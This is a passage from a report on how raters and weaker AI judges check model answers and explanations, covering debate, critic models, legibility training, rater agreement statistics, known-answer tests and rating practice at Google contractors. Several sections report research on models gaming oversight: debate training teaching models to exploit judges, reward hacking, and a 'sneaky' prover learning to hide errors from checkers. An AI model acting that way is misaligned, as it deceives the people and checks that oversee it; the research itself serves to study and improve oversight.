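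Kenton and colleagues also tested a version of consultancy that is closer to ordinary rating, in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

The debates about unfamiliar science had no hidden text and no verified quotations, which may be why people gained less from them. A debater could still mention something a judge half remembered. In the debate on supersonic flight, one side named Concorde and gave the year it entered commercial service. The other, writing at the same time, argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had heard of Concorde could see the error, but one who hadn't would have had to choose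 between two confident claims.

### Weak models that judge stronger ones

Human ratings are expensive, so companies increasingly use models as raters, and these can be weaker than the models they rate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this case using programming problems and grid puzzles with established answers. The judge saw the whole problem and the answer given by another model, the proposer. In the debates, a critic as strong as the proposer could agree or disagree with the answer. In the consultancies, the proposer defended its answer with no critic present.

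Elasky and colleagues scored the judges on how well they identified both right and wrong answers. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models tested and had no measurable effect on the other two. For the three pairs that improved, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points and the share of right answers that judges rejected hardly changed. Certification needs this kind of improvement, which raises the likelihood ratio without making judges reject many more right answers.

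Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic had written. The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked something out for itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Did debate help? | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Yes | 99% | 98% |
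| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | No | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | No | 67% | 53% |

The judge gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped checking once there was a critic, and summarized the disagreement instead. People can do something similar, as when readers of explanations opened fewer of the accompanying documents. The researchers can't say which condition matters more, because there were only five pairs, and both conditions held for the three that improved while neither held for the other two.

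Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A company could therefore get most of the improvement from a single independent critique, which costs less than a debate.

Rebuttals may still be useful in training, which Elasky and colleagues didn't test. Carro and colleagues describe two other experiments from 2026 that trained models through debate. In one, the models became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate led to less "reward hacking" (earning high scores without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on AI feedback did.

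### Critiques that point out flaws

A critique can also go straight to a human rater. In an early test, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who saw model-written critiques found more flaws in answers and gave lower ratings, in about the same time. These stricter ratings are better evidence only if the critiques lower ratings more for wrong answers than for right ones.

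In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code. They compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critique to the contractor's 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of the bugs that other contractors had planted than the reviewers did.

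The researchers then ran a version of CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a flaw serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of them. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The comparison also relies on the reviewers' judgement of whether the flaw was real.

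CriticGPT invented bugs more often than human reviewers did. People who worked with it invented fewer bugs than the model did alone, and they wrote more thorough reviews than people who worked without it. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether the improved reviews led to better models.

Critiques can still help even if invented flaws lead raters to reject some right answers. In the running example, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. If critiques persuade raters to reject 9 of the 18 wrong answers they had accepted and 7 of the 63 right ones, raters will then accept 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the ratio will rise to about 2.7.

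Training a critic on human ratings raises the same problem as training a model to explain itself, because raters may not be able to tell whether a criticism is true. McAleese and colleagues addressed this by paying contractors to plant bugs and describe them. Raters comparing critiques could then use a description of at least one real flaw to see which critiques had found it. They agreed with one another more often when they had such a description.

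### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also try to change what the model writes instead of helping the rater. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

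The researchers then added a much smaller model as a checker, typically with about a thousandth of the computing power behind its training, and repeated these steps:

1. They train the checker to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. They train the larger model to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for right solutions that the checker finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the checker finds convincing.
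3. They add the new solutions to the checker's training examples and start again.

The aim is a checker that accepts right solutions and rejects wrong ones, even when a capable model's output is designed to fool it. In this report's terms, the checker's likelihood ratio should stay high on such output.

After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those the model had written before this training, and many more of the solutions were right. But the model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". With a checker ten times smaller still, training became unstable, and with one as large as the main model, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

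In a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed, contractors also became worse at spotting mistakes in the sneaky solutions. The same model wrote both the honest and the sneaky solutions, under different instructions. So this training can make honest work easier to check while teaching a model to hide its errors. A company would need to know which kind of solution its raters were reading.

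The method also needs problems with known answers, at least during training. School mathematics suits it because each step of a solution follows from the last, and a reader who knows arithmetic can check it. A clearer account of the eight compounds could still omit the second structure of N₂O₃.

### Objections that a rater can test

Suppose a critic tells the school-leaver that "five" is probably wrong because nitrogen oxides often contain bridging oxygen atoms. This argument might persuade the school-leaver, but they can't test it, and a critic could write an equally plausible one against a right answer. If the critic instead says that N₂O₃ has a second structure and names the page of a reference work that shows it, the school-leaver can check the page, which wouldn't support a false claim.

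Several of the successful critiques in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were of this second kind. For example, the critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge can trace what the program does with that input. On the programming problems, the researchers also tried replacing the critic with a second consultant. This gave the judge another set of arguments but no independent check, and it didn't close the gap with debate for the pair of models that debate had helped.

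A rater can still get the check wrong. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of debate treat the human's occasional judgements as correct by definition. They therefore don't account for a person who looks at the right page and misreads the diagram. Raters also can't test an objection that nobody raises. A critic that also accounts for only one structure of N₂O₃ will not object to "five", and the school-leaver may take its approval as confirmation.

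## How ratings of explanations are validated

Even if a company helps its raters, it must find out how often they approve wrong answers. It can measure this only on questions whose right answers are known. For other questions, companies and researchers rely on indirect checks, such as whether raters agree with one another or would give the same score again. These checks can expose bad ratings, but passing them is much weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate.

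### Agreement between raters

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers and each accepts 80. They both accept 67 and both reject 7, so they agree on 74. That sounds respectable, but two people who each accepted 80 answers at random would agree on about 68, since both would accept 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4 (0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two raters, measures how much of the possible improvement on chance they achieved:

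$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.74 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.19$$

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It also works for rating scales, where a 5 and a 6 can count as closer than a 1 and a 7.

Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, asked people to score human-written explanations, such as reasons for calling a political claim false, from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers first used Mechanical Turk workers who had had at least 98% of their earlier work approved. Agreement among these workers was low (an alpha of 0.139), so a high approval rate did not mean that they applied the scale in the same way.

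The researchers then hired graduate students, trained them with examples of low, moderate and high quality, and tested them on ten scores. Seven of the eight candidates got at least nine right, one on a second attempt. The seven reached an alpha of 0.721.

The researchers changed the people, the training and the selection at once, so we can't tell which raised agreement. But the training and the test both pushed raters towards the researchers' own idea of quality. That suits what Coyne calls extension, in which raters stand in for the designers. The higher agreement doesn't show that the explanations they scored highly were true.

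High agreement among raters may mean only that the same things persuade them. Suppose half of a set of answers are right, and half of the explanations read smoothly, whether or not the answer is right. Two raters who accept every smooth explanation and reject the rest would always agree with each other, but they would be right about only half of the answers.

| Pair of raters | Agreement | Kappa | Likelihood ratio of one rater's acceptance |
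|---|---|---|---|
| Two school-leavers who accept every smooth explanation and no others | 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Two chemists who are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently | 68% | 0.36 | 4 |

A company that chose the pair of raters with the higher kappa would choose the pair whose approval is no evidence that an explanation is correct. Hiring more school-leavers wouldn't help. Dietrich and List show that adding jurors who share the same evidence can't make a verdict more reliable than that evidence allows, and the same applies to these raters.

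Low agreement can show that a group of raters is unreliable, although high agreement can't show that they are reliable. When two raters disagree about whether an answer is right, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 32% of answers, their error rates must average at least 16%.

Models often agree with one another more than people do, which makes them attractive as replacements. In a pilot study on questions in astronomy, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found that human raters chose the same label 41% to 44% of the time, a kappa of only 0.17. Two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, a kappa of 0.60. The models may have judged better, or they may have learned the same habits from similar training data, and kappa can't tell us which. *Before You Continue* (2026), which tests whether chatbots notice urgent dangers,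 reports a kappa of 0.93 between automated judges but only 0.53 between a human auditor and the recorded labels. (The two figures seem to cover different sets of labels, so the gap is only a rough guide.)

Experts may agree least on soundness, the quality that matters most here. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect, and soundness was the hardest quality to agree on.

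### Whether raters stand by their own judgements

A company can also show the same rater the same item twice. If the rater accepts an answer the first time and rejects it the second, one of the judgments is wrong, and the rater may never have had an opinion about it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated political questions months later.

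Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used to train models are like this, especially on questions of value. They propose repeating items in later sessions, rewording them and varying the order of the responses. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

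The choice of which raters to keep can change nearly one label in five. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were more accurate, because removing any group of raters will flip some close majorities, and there is no independent record of which prompts are harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues themselves describe a mistake that repeating the ratings can't reveal. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent scores for the wrong quality. Similarly, a school-leaver who accepts "five" as the answer to the bridging-oxo question this week will probably accept it next week for the same reason.

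Raters may not recognize their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses, choose the better one, and then justify the choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected response and presented it as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never noticed any.

One participant chose an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star by describing the connection with Venus. The next page replaced it with an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

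Some of the choices in that 91% may have been well founded, because participants couldn't see the two responses side by side and may have forgotten which one they had picked. Some justifications drew on the response the participant had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only in a questionnaire at the end.

The experiment is more troubling for written justifications, which NVIDIA's guidelines require. When Wu's participants justified choices they hadn't made, their justifications were as long as those for their real choices and took about as much time. A fluent justification is therefore poor evidence of the rater's reasons at the time of choosing. It is even weaker evidence that the rater checked the response, though a company might take it as a sign of that.

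A common check on a reward model is how often it predicts the preferred response in a pair, but this check can also miss bad comparisons. Wu reversed 10% of the training comparisons at random, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap between the scores that the smaller of two reward models gave to preferred and rejected responses.

### Items with known answers

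The most direct method is to mix answers that experts have already checked into the raters' ordinary work without telling the raters which ones were checked. The company can then count how many right and wrong answers the raters accept, and calculate the likelihood ratio of an acceptance. Zhu and colleagues' measure of error verifiability also requires known answers. If there aren't enough natural mistakes, someone can add them, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did by inserting bugs into code.

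The company wants to use the results to learn about answers it can't check. Its reasoning might go like this:

1. Raters accept 10% of wrong answers on items with known answers.
2. On the other items, the model's mistakes are about as easy to spot, and the raters work in the same way.
3. So raters accept about 10% of wrong answers there too.

Establishing the first step takes a moderate number of items. The hospital in the earlier example needed a false acceptance rate of no more than 11%. Raters who accepted 11% of wrong answers would still reject 26 in a row about 5% of the time (0.89²⁶). So if the raters being tested reject every answer in a random sample of 26 wrong answers, the company can be fairly confident that their true rate is below 11%. The stricter standard, under which 99% of approved answers had to be right, allowed a rate of only about 2%, so the company would need a sample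 of about 150 wrong answers, again with no mistakes. It would need a separate sample for each kind of question and each group of raters.

The second step is more likely to fail. Questions with known answers are often easier, because somebody has managed to answer them. Raters who recognize a test item may take more care with it. Further training since the test may also have made the model's mistakes more convincing.

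Planted mistakes are a particular problem because people plant the mistakes they can think of. The raters described earlier accepted 10% of wrong answers with clumsy explanations and 90% of wrong answers whose explanations left something out. If four fifths of the planted mistakes are clumsy and the rest are omissions, the raters will accept 26% of them. If four fifths of the model's own mistakes are omissions, they will accept 74%. If they accept 90% of right answers in both cases, the test will give a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, when the true figure is about 1.2.

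Test items should also come with the kind of explanation that raters will see in real work. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 14 AI judges. The judges saw an image, a question about it and an answer, sometimes with an explanation. The researchers changed only the explanations.

| What the judges saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
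|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 76.7% | 57.6% | 1.33 |
| Answer and a plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | 1.24 |

A company that tested these judges on answers without explanations would have underestimated how many wrong answers they would accept in practice. It might have missed the change if it had looked only at overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. This is a good reason to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

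Nobody can test the second step directly on questions that no expert can answer. The nearest substitute is to give raters questions that are too hard for them but not for an expert, as Palod and colleagues did with school-leavers. A company would still have to assume that experts facing very hard questions make mistakes in much the same way as school-leavers facing entrance-exam problems.

### When the reference answer is wrong

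Known answers can be wrong, even when specialists wrote them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with solutions from the specialists who contributed them. The researchers at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In each of these cases, the model's answer matched the corrected solution, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

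Published tests also contain errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six sets of physics questions. In the three sets drawn from public sources, the physicists examined 152 cases in which a model had apparently failed, and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, reference answers or marking. In one case, the marking program gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

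Errors in the references can make raters look less accurate than they are. Suppose raters accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a ratio of 9. If one in ten of the answers marked wrong is actually right, raters will seem to accept 18% of wrong answers, and the measured ratio will fall to 5.

Faulty references can also make bad raters look good. If the reference answer to the bridging-oxo question were "five", the school-leaver who accepted "five" would pass the test. These mistakes are harder to find, because people usually recheck a reference when a model disagrees with it. For four of the six sets, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which every attempt by one model had been marked wrong. That review would have missed any reference answer that contained the same mistake as the model's answer.

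### Experts as the standard

When nobody can establish an answer, researchers sometimes use expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to score model-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four people independently scored each group of three proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, experts agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Estimated agreement was 68% for revised judgements that they held with strong confidence. Some disagreements had a simple cause that discussion could correct, such as one person misreading a proposal. Others were about whether a technique would work.

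Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points between the proposals, which left a final set of 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that human researchers match these labels 77% of the time. For this estimate, they took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen member of the other discussion pair and counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred, so the two scores could come from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both.

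The 77% agreement rate describes the clearest cases, because the selection removed pairs on which experts were unsure or saw little difference. It also doesn't measure accuracy. If the experts were equally good and made mistakes independently, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. But people in one field share training and fashions, so they may also make the same mistakes. The labels record what experts thought of the proposals, and only carrying out the research would show which were better.

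The time the experts spent also matters. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the experts had about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. In that case they were like Alston's believers, who are competent but hurried, and calling their ratings "expert labels" doesn't solve the problem.

A company could test its raters against expert labels like these, but a high score would show only that the raters agree with the experts. The more often the experts have been right about similar questions, the better evidence this agreement is that the raters are right too.

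### Paying raters to predict one another

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a way to reward honest reports when nobody knows the right answers. It pays each rater according to how their report relates to another rater's.

A simple bonus for agreement would pay people to accept everything. One later version avoids this by paying a rater £1 when their verdict matches another rater's on the same answer, and taking away £1 when it matches that rater's verdict on a different answer. On average, the rater earns

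$$P(\text{match on the same answer}) - P(\text{match on different answers}).$$

Someone who accepts everything matches the other rater equally often on shared and different answers, and so earns nothing. The two chemists in the earlier example match on 68% of shared answers but only 50% of different answers, since each accepts half of them, so each earns 18 pence per answer on average. If one of them started guessing, that chemist's earnings would fall to zero. Each chemist therefore earns more by being honest than by guessing or accepting everything, as long as the other is honest.

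The scheme works much less well when raters can use an easy cue. The two school-leavers who accept every smooth explanation match on all shared answers and on half of the different ones, so each earns 50 pence, nearly three times as much as a chemist. A chemist who joined a group of such raters would match them half the time on both kinds of answer and earn nothing. Raters can reach this result without conspiring, just by noticing or happening to respond to the same feature of the text.

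Under this formula, the average payment is observed agreement minus chance agreement, which is the numerator of kappa, so the scheme has the same weakness as kappa. It pays people for having information in common, whether that information is about chemistry or style.

In this setting, a report is "truthful" if it matches what the rater observed. A school-leaver who found the bridging-oxo explanation convincing is being truthful when they accept it. Peer prediction might stop that rater from guessing or copying, but it can't supply the missing structure of N₂O₃. A company could add items with known answers to penalize reliance on style, but then those answers, rather than peer prediction, would connect payment to truth.

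### Predicting what the model will do

Raters can test whether an explanation helps them predict a model's answers to related questions, even when they can't tell whether the original answer is right. Chen, Zhong and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

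In the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered and explained yes-or-no questions, and models then wrote related questions. People used each explanation to infer how the model would answer the related questions, skipping any that the explanation didn't settle. Their inferences matched the model's actual answers about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% of the time for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing.

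In one case, GPT-4 wrote that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. It then wrote that pork belly would not be hard to find in the same city. The first explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it was a poor predictor of the model's next answer.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. The correlation between plausibility and successful prediction was only 0.01 or 0.02, while different people's ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38. People therefore agreed somewhat about which explanations sounded good, but those explanations were no better for predicting the model. The researchers compared only four explanations for each question, all from two related models, so plausibility might be more useful for telling very good explanations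 from very bad ones.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the test to longer texts. They broke each of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into separate points and checked whether the model's output for a new input followed them. The output followed 81% to 89% of the points when the model summarized news, but only 51% to 59% when it gave medical suggestions. An explanation such as "the summary should include the key event" is easy to satisfy, whereas medical advice can change with one symptom. The medical figures are less certain because annotators found that only 57% of the medical explanations had been broken up correctly.

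*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared people's predictions with and without explanations. The 28 participants first guessed GPT-4's answer to an altered question from its answer to the original, then guessed again after reading its explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of 14 correct guesses out of 700, which could be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Everyone guessed without the explanation first, so some of this increase may have come from thinking about the question twice.

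Some explanations led people away from a correct guess. One participant read that mail carriers' work was less dangerous than certain other jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

Explanations helped AI judges far more than they helped people, raising a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. The comparison is rough because the AI judges worked on a wider set of explanations. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about using measures with models as the predictors, including Mayne and colleagues', to learn what helps people.

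This method helps raters in the school-leaver's position because they can check their predictions against the model's own behaviour. The bridging-oxo explanation describes N₂O₃ with its two nitrogen atoms bonded directly, so a reader would expect the model to answer "no" when asked whether the compound has a bridging oxygen atom. If it answers "yes", the school-leaver has found a contradiction worth following up. Otherwise, the explanation passes the test even though the original answer is wrong, just as a model would pass if it consistently answered as though all birds can fly.

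### Whether people can judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of the measurement of faithfulness, because anyone who understood a model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject comparisons with explanations that people have written for the right answers, since those show how a person thinks the model ought to reason. And they reject tests of whether users make better decisions, because their imaginary system of random highlights would pass. They worry, for example, that a criminal court judge who sees a prediction that someone will reoffend could mistake a convincing explanation for the real basis of the prediction.

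Chen and colleagues' result supports the conclusion, since people's opinions of an explanation had almost no relation to how well it predicted the model's behavior. But the same experiment shows that people can help test explanations without deciding whether they are faithful. Participants made inferences about the model from its explanations, and the researchers checked those inferences against the model's later answers. Jacovi and Goldberg list a similar procedure among existing methods, so their objection is best read as applying to people's opinions of explanations.

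The premise also has exceptions. People who trained a model to have a particular habit can know one cause of its behaviour without understanding the rest. If they trained it to favour the first option in a list, and its explanation for a choice doesn't mention the order, they have good evidence that the explanation is incomplete. A rater could reach the same judgement if told about the habit. But this method has the same limitation as planting errors, because a model that reports planted habits may still not report habits that nobody planted.

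Explanations are also hard to validate without human raters. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared the words in a question that most influenced a model's answer with those that most influenced its explanation. In one example, a model answered "windy", and "sails" was among the words that most influenced that answer. The best-matching explanation drew on the same words and said that wind fills sails, while the worst-matching one was about calm seas.

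Admoni and colleagues estimated each word's influence in two ways. They removed words to see how the output changed, and they used the model's internal gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each word. They trained models to give explanations that better matched these estimates. The improvement carried over to new subjects but not from one method to the other. The researchers conclude that the two methods capture different notions of a word's relevance.

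The scores were also about the same for right and wrong answers. On one set of questions, the larger model averaged 18.6 out of 100 when it was right and 18.2 when it was wrong. So even a good measure of this kind wouldn't show that an answer was correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument therefore holds for a rater whose only information is a single answer and its explanation, but not for people who can observe the model's behaviour on other questions or who know something about how it was made.

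### Descriptions of a model's internal activity

Another approach is to examine a model's activations, the large sets of numbers it produces while it works. Researchers have trained other models to describe these in English. One such system, the natural language autoencoder, has a "verbalizer" that writes a description of an activation and a "reconstructor" that tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the system when the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

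Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. If a verbalizer wrote "Paris" whenever the model was processing something about Rome, and the reconstructor had learned to map "Paris" to those activations, the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false.

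Developers partly guard against private codes like this by first training both parts on descriptions written by another model, so the system starts out using words in their ordinary sense (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). But the descriptions can still include details that come from the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than the activation. Zhao, He and colleagues likewise warn in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) that existing methods can leave things out or invent them.

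*Alignment and Control* (2026) describes work by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues on "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about activations. The researchers built oracles from models with a planted fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. Each oracle could detect the other fixation but tended to miss its own. A company that built its oracle from the model it wanted to inspect could therefore miss the habits it was looking for.

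These tools are useful enough that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, but Jack Lindsey writes in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A description of activations is also a model-written explanation that raters can't verify. It might reveal that a model was guessing, or that it internally represented its answer as false, and either would be a good reason to withhold approval. It wouldn't reveal an honest mistake in the same way. If the model had never learned the second structure of N₂O₃, an accurate description of its activations would not show that anything was missing.

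### The methods compared

| Method | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | Whether raters apply a standard in the same way | Whether they share a mistake |
| Repeated items | Whether a rater's verdict is stable | Whether the stable verdict is right |
| Swapped choices | Whether raters recognize their own choices | Whether those choices were right |
| Known-answer items | How often raters accept right and wrong answers to questions like those tested | Other kinds of question, and errors in the reference answers |
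| Planted errors | Whether raters notice mistakes that somebody thought to plant | Mistakes that nobody thought of |
| Expert judgement | Whether raters agree with experts | Whether the experts are right |
| Peer prediction | Whether raters' reports contain information they have in common | Whether that information is about truth or style |
| Predicting the model's behaviour | Whether an explanation helps readers foresee the model's other answers | Whether any of the answers are right |
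| Comparing influences on answer and explanation | Whether the same words in the question influenced both | How the model used those words, and whether it was right |
| Descriptions of internal activity | Usually, whether the text is enough to identify an activation | Whether the description is accurate, and whether the model's answer is right |

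## Rating work as it is practised

Some companies test their raters on items with known answers, but they seldom publish the results. Most of what the public knows about real rating work comes from a few developers' papers, leaked instructions and the raters themselves.

### How three developers chose their raters in 2022

Three papers from 2022 describe how leading developers chose and instructed raters. The models in these papers are long obsolete, but each developer dealt differently with raters who might not know whether an answer was true.

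For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, partly by testing whether they agreed with the researchers. These raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When criteria conflicted, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from ratings that followed different priorities from the ones OpenAI used to evaluate InstructGPT.

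Anthropic's Bai and colleagues selected crowd workers for their writing. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the researchers expected good writers to be better judges of which responses were helpful and harmless. The raters and the researchers preferred the same response only about 63% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. (Lodoen and Orchard describe this as agreement among the raters, but Anthropic's paper compares the raters with its own researchers.)

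DeepMind's Glaese and colleagues asked raters narrower questions. Their chatbot, Sparrow, could show a passage from the web alongside a factual answer, and raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the passage supported it. The raters found that the passage supported the answer 78% of the time. People can often judge support without knowing the subject, so the question about support suits raters who can't verify the answer. But a page that shows only one structure of N₂O₃ would support the bridging-oxo explanation, and the answer would still be wrong.

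### Rating the parts you understand

In December 2024 TechCrunch obtained new guidance for the contractors who rated Google's Gemini through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Under the old guidelines, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters were to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new ones read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to rate the parts of the prompt they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

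One contractor objected, "I thought the point of skipping was to increase accuracy." Skipping a task under the old rule gave someone better qualified a chance to take it.

Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change needn't affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were scoring only what they understood. Android Authority agreed that a response has many qualities besides technical accuracy, but thought the change looked like lowering standards to process more data.

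Google's defence is reasonable for style and format. A school-leaver who follows the new rule can report that the bridging-oxo explanation answers the question, covers all eight compounds, counts them consistently and is easy to read, and can note that they couldn't judge some parts. They can't confirm that "five" is correct, because that depends on every compound, including the one they know nothing about. If the form has a single score for the whole response, that score will seem to cover the parts the rater left out.

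Combining many such ratings doesn't solve this. Suppose one version of Gemini answers 70 of 100 specialist questions correctly in dense paragraphs, and another answers 60 correctly in clear, well-organized ones. Raters who score what they understand will tend to prefer the second version, and asking more of them will make that preference look more certain. The scores would be a good measure of clarity, but Google would be wrong to treat them as a measure of accuracy.

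Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had just released, which tests whether responses are accurate to the material supplied with the question. Like Sparrow's raters, it can show that an answer fits a source but not that the source is complete.

Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, describes similar instructions from earlier, when Google's chatbot was called Bard. Raters sometimes had only three minutes per response. They were to grade some answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, and the guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one example from the training documents, raters had to assess the chatbot's recommended doses of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

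### Five minutes for each task

Raters have since described their work in more detail. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the nonprofit TechEquity, presents a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. The two groups recruited participants through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The participants also included search raters and content moderators, so the percentages don't describe raters of explanations specifically.

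Of these workers, 69% had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of that group felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One contractor on Google projects described fact-checking all day with five minutes per task. A former worker for the platform Outlier recalled having five minutes to read an essay-length response, grade it and write feedback. Some workers said they received no pay for extra minutes.

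Workers were also often assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. In the survey, 46% said this happened at least once a week. The survey's summary gives 87% as the share "regularly" assigned such tasks, but this seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never". Only 14% found the standards for keeping their job completely clear.

Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater who worked on Google's models, said that when raters didn't know something, managers told them to ask Gemini instead of doing their own research, so that they could finish in five minutes. A rater who does this is using Google's model to check its own work. If Gemini had left out the second structure of N₂O₃ when it wrote the explanation, it might well leave it out again when the rater asked.

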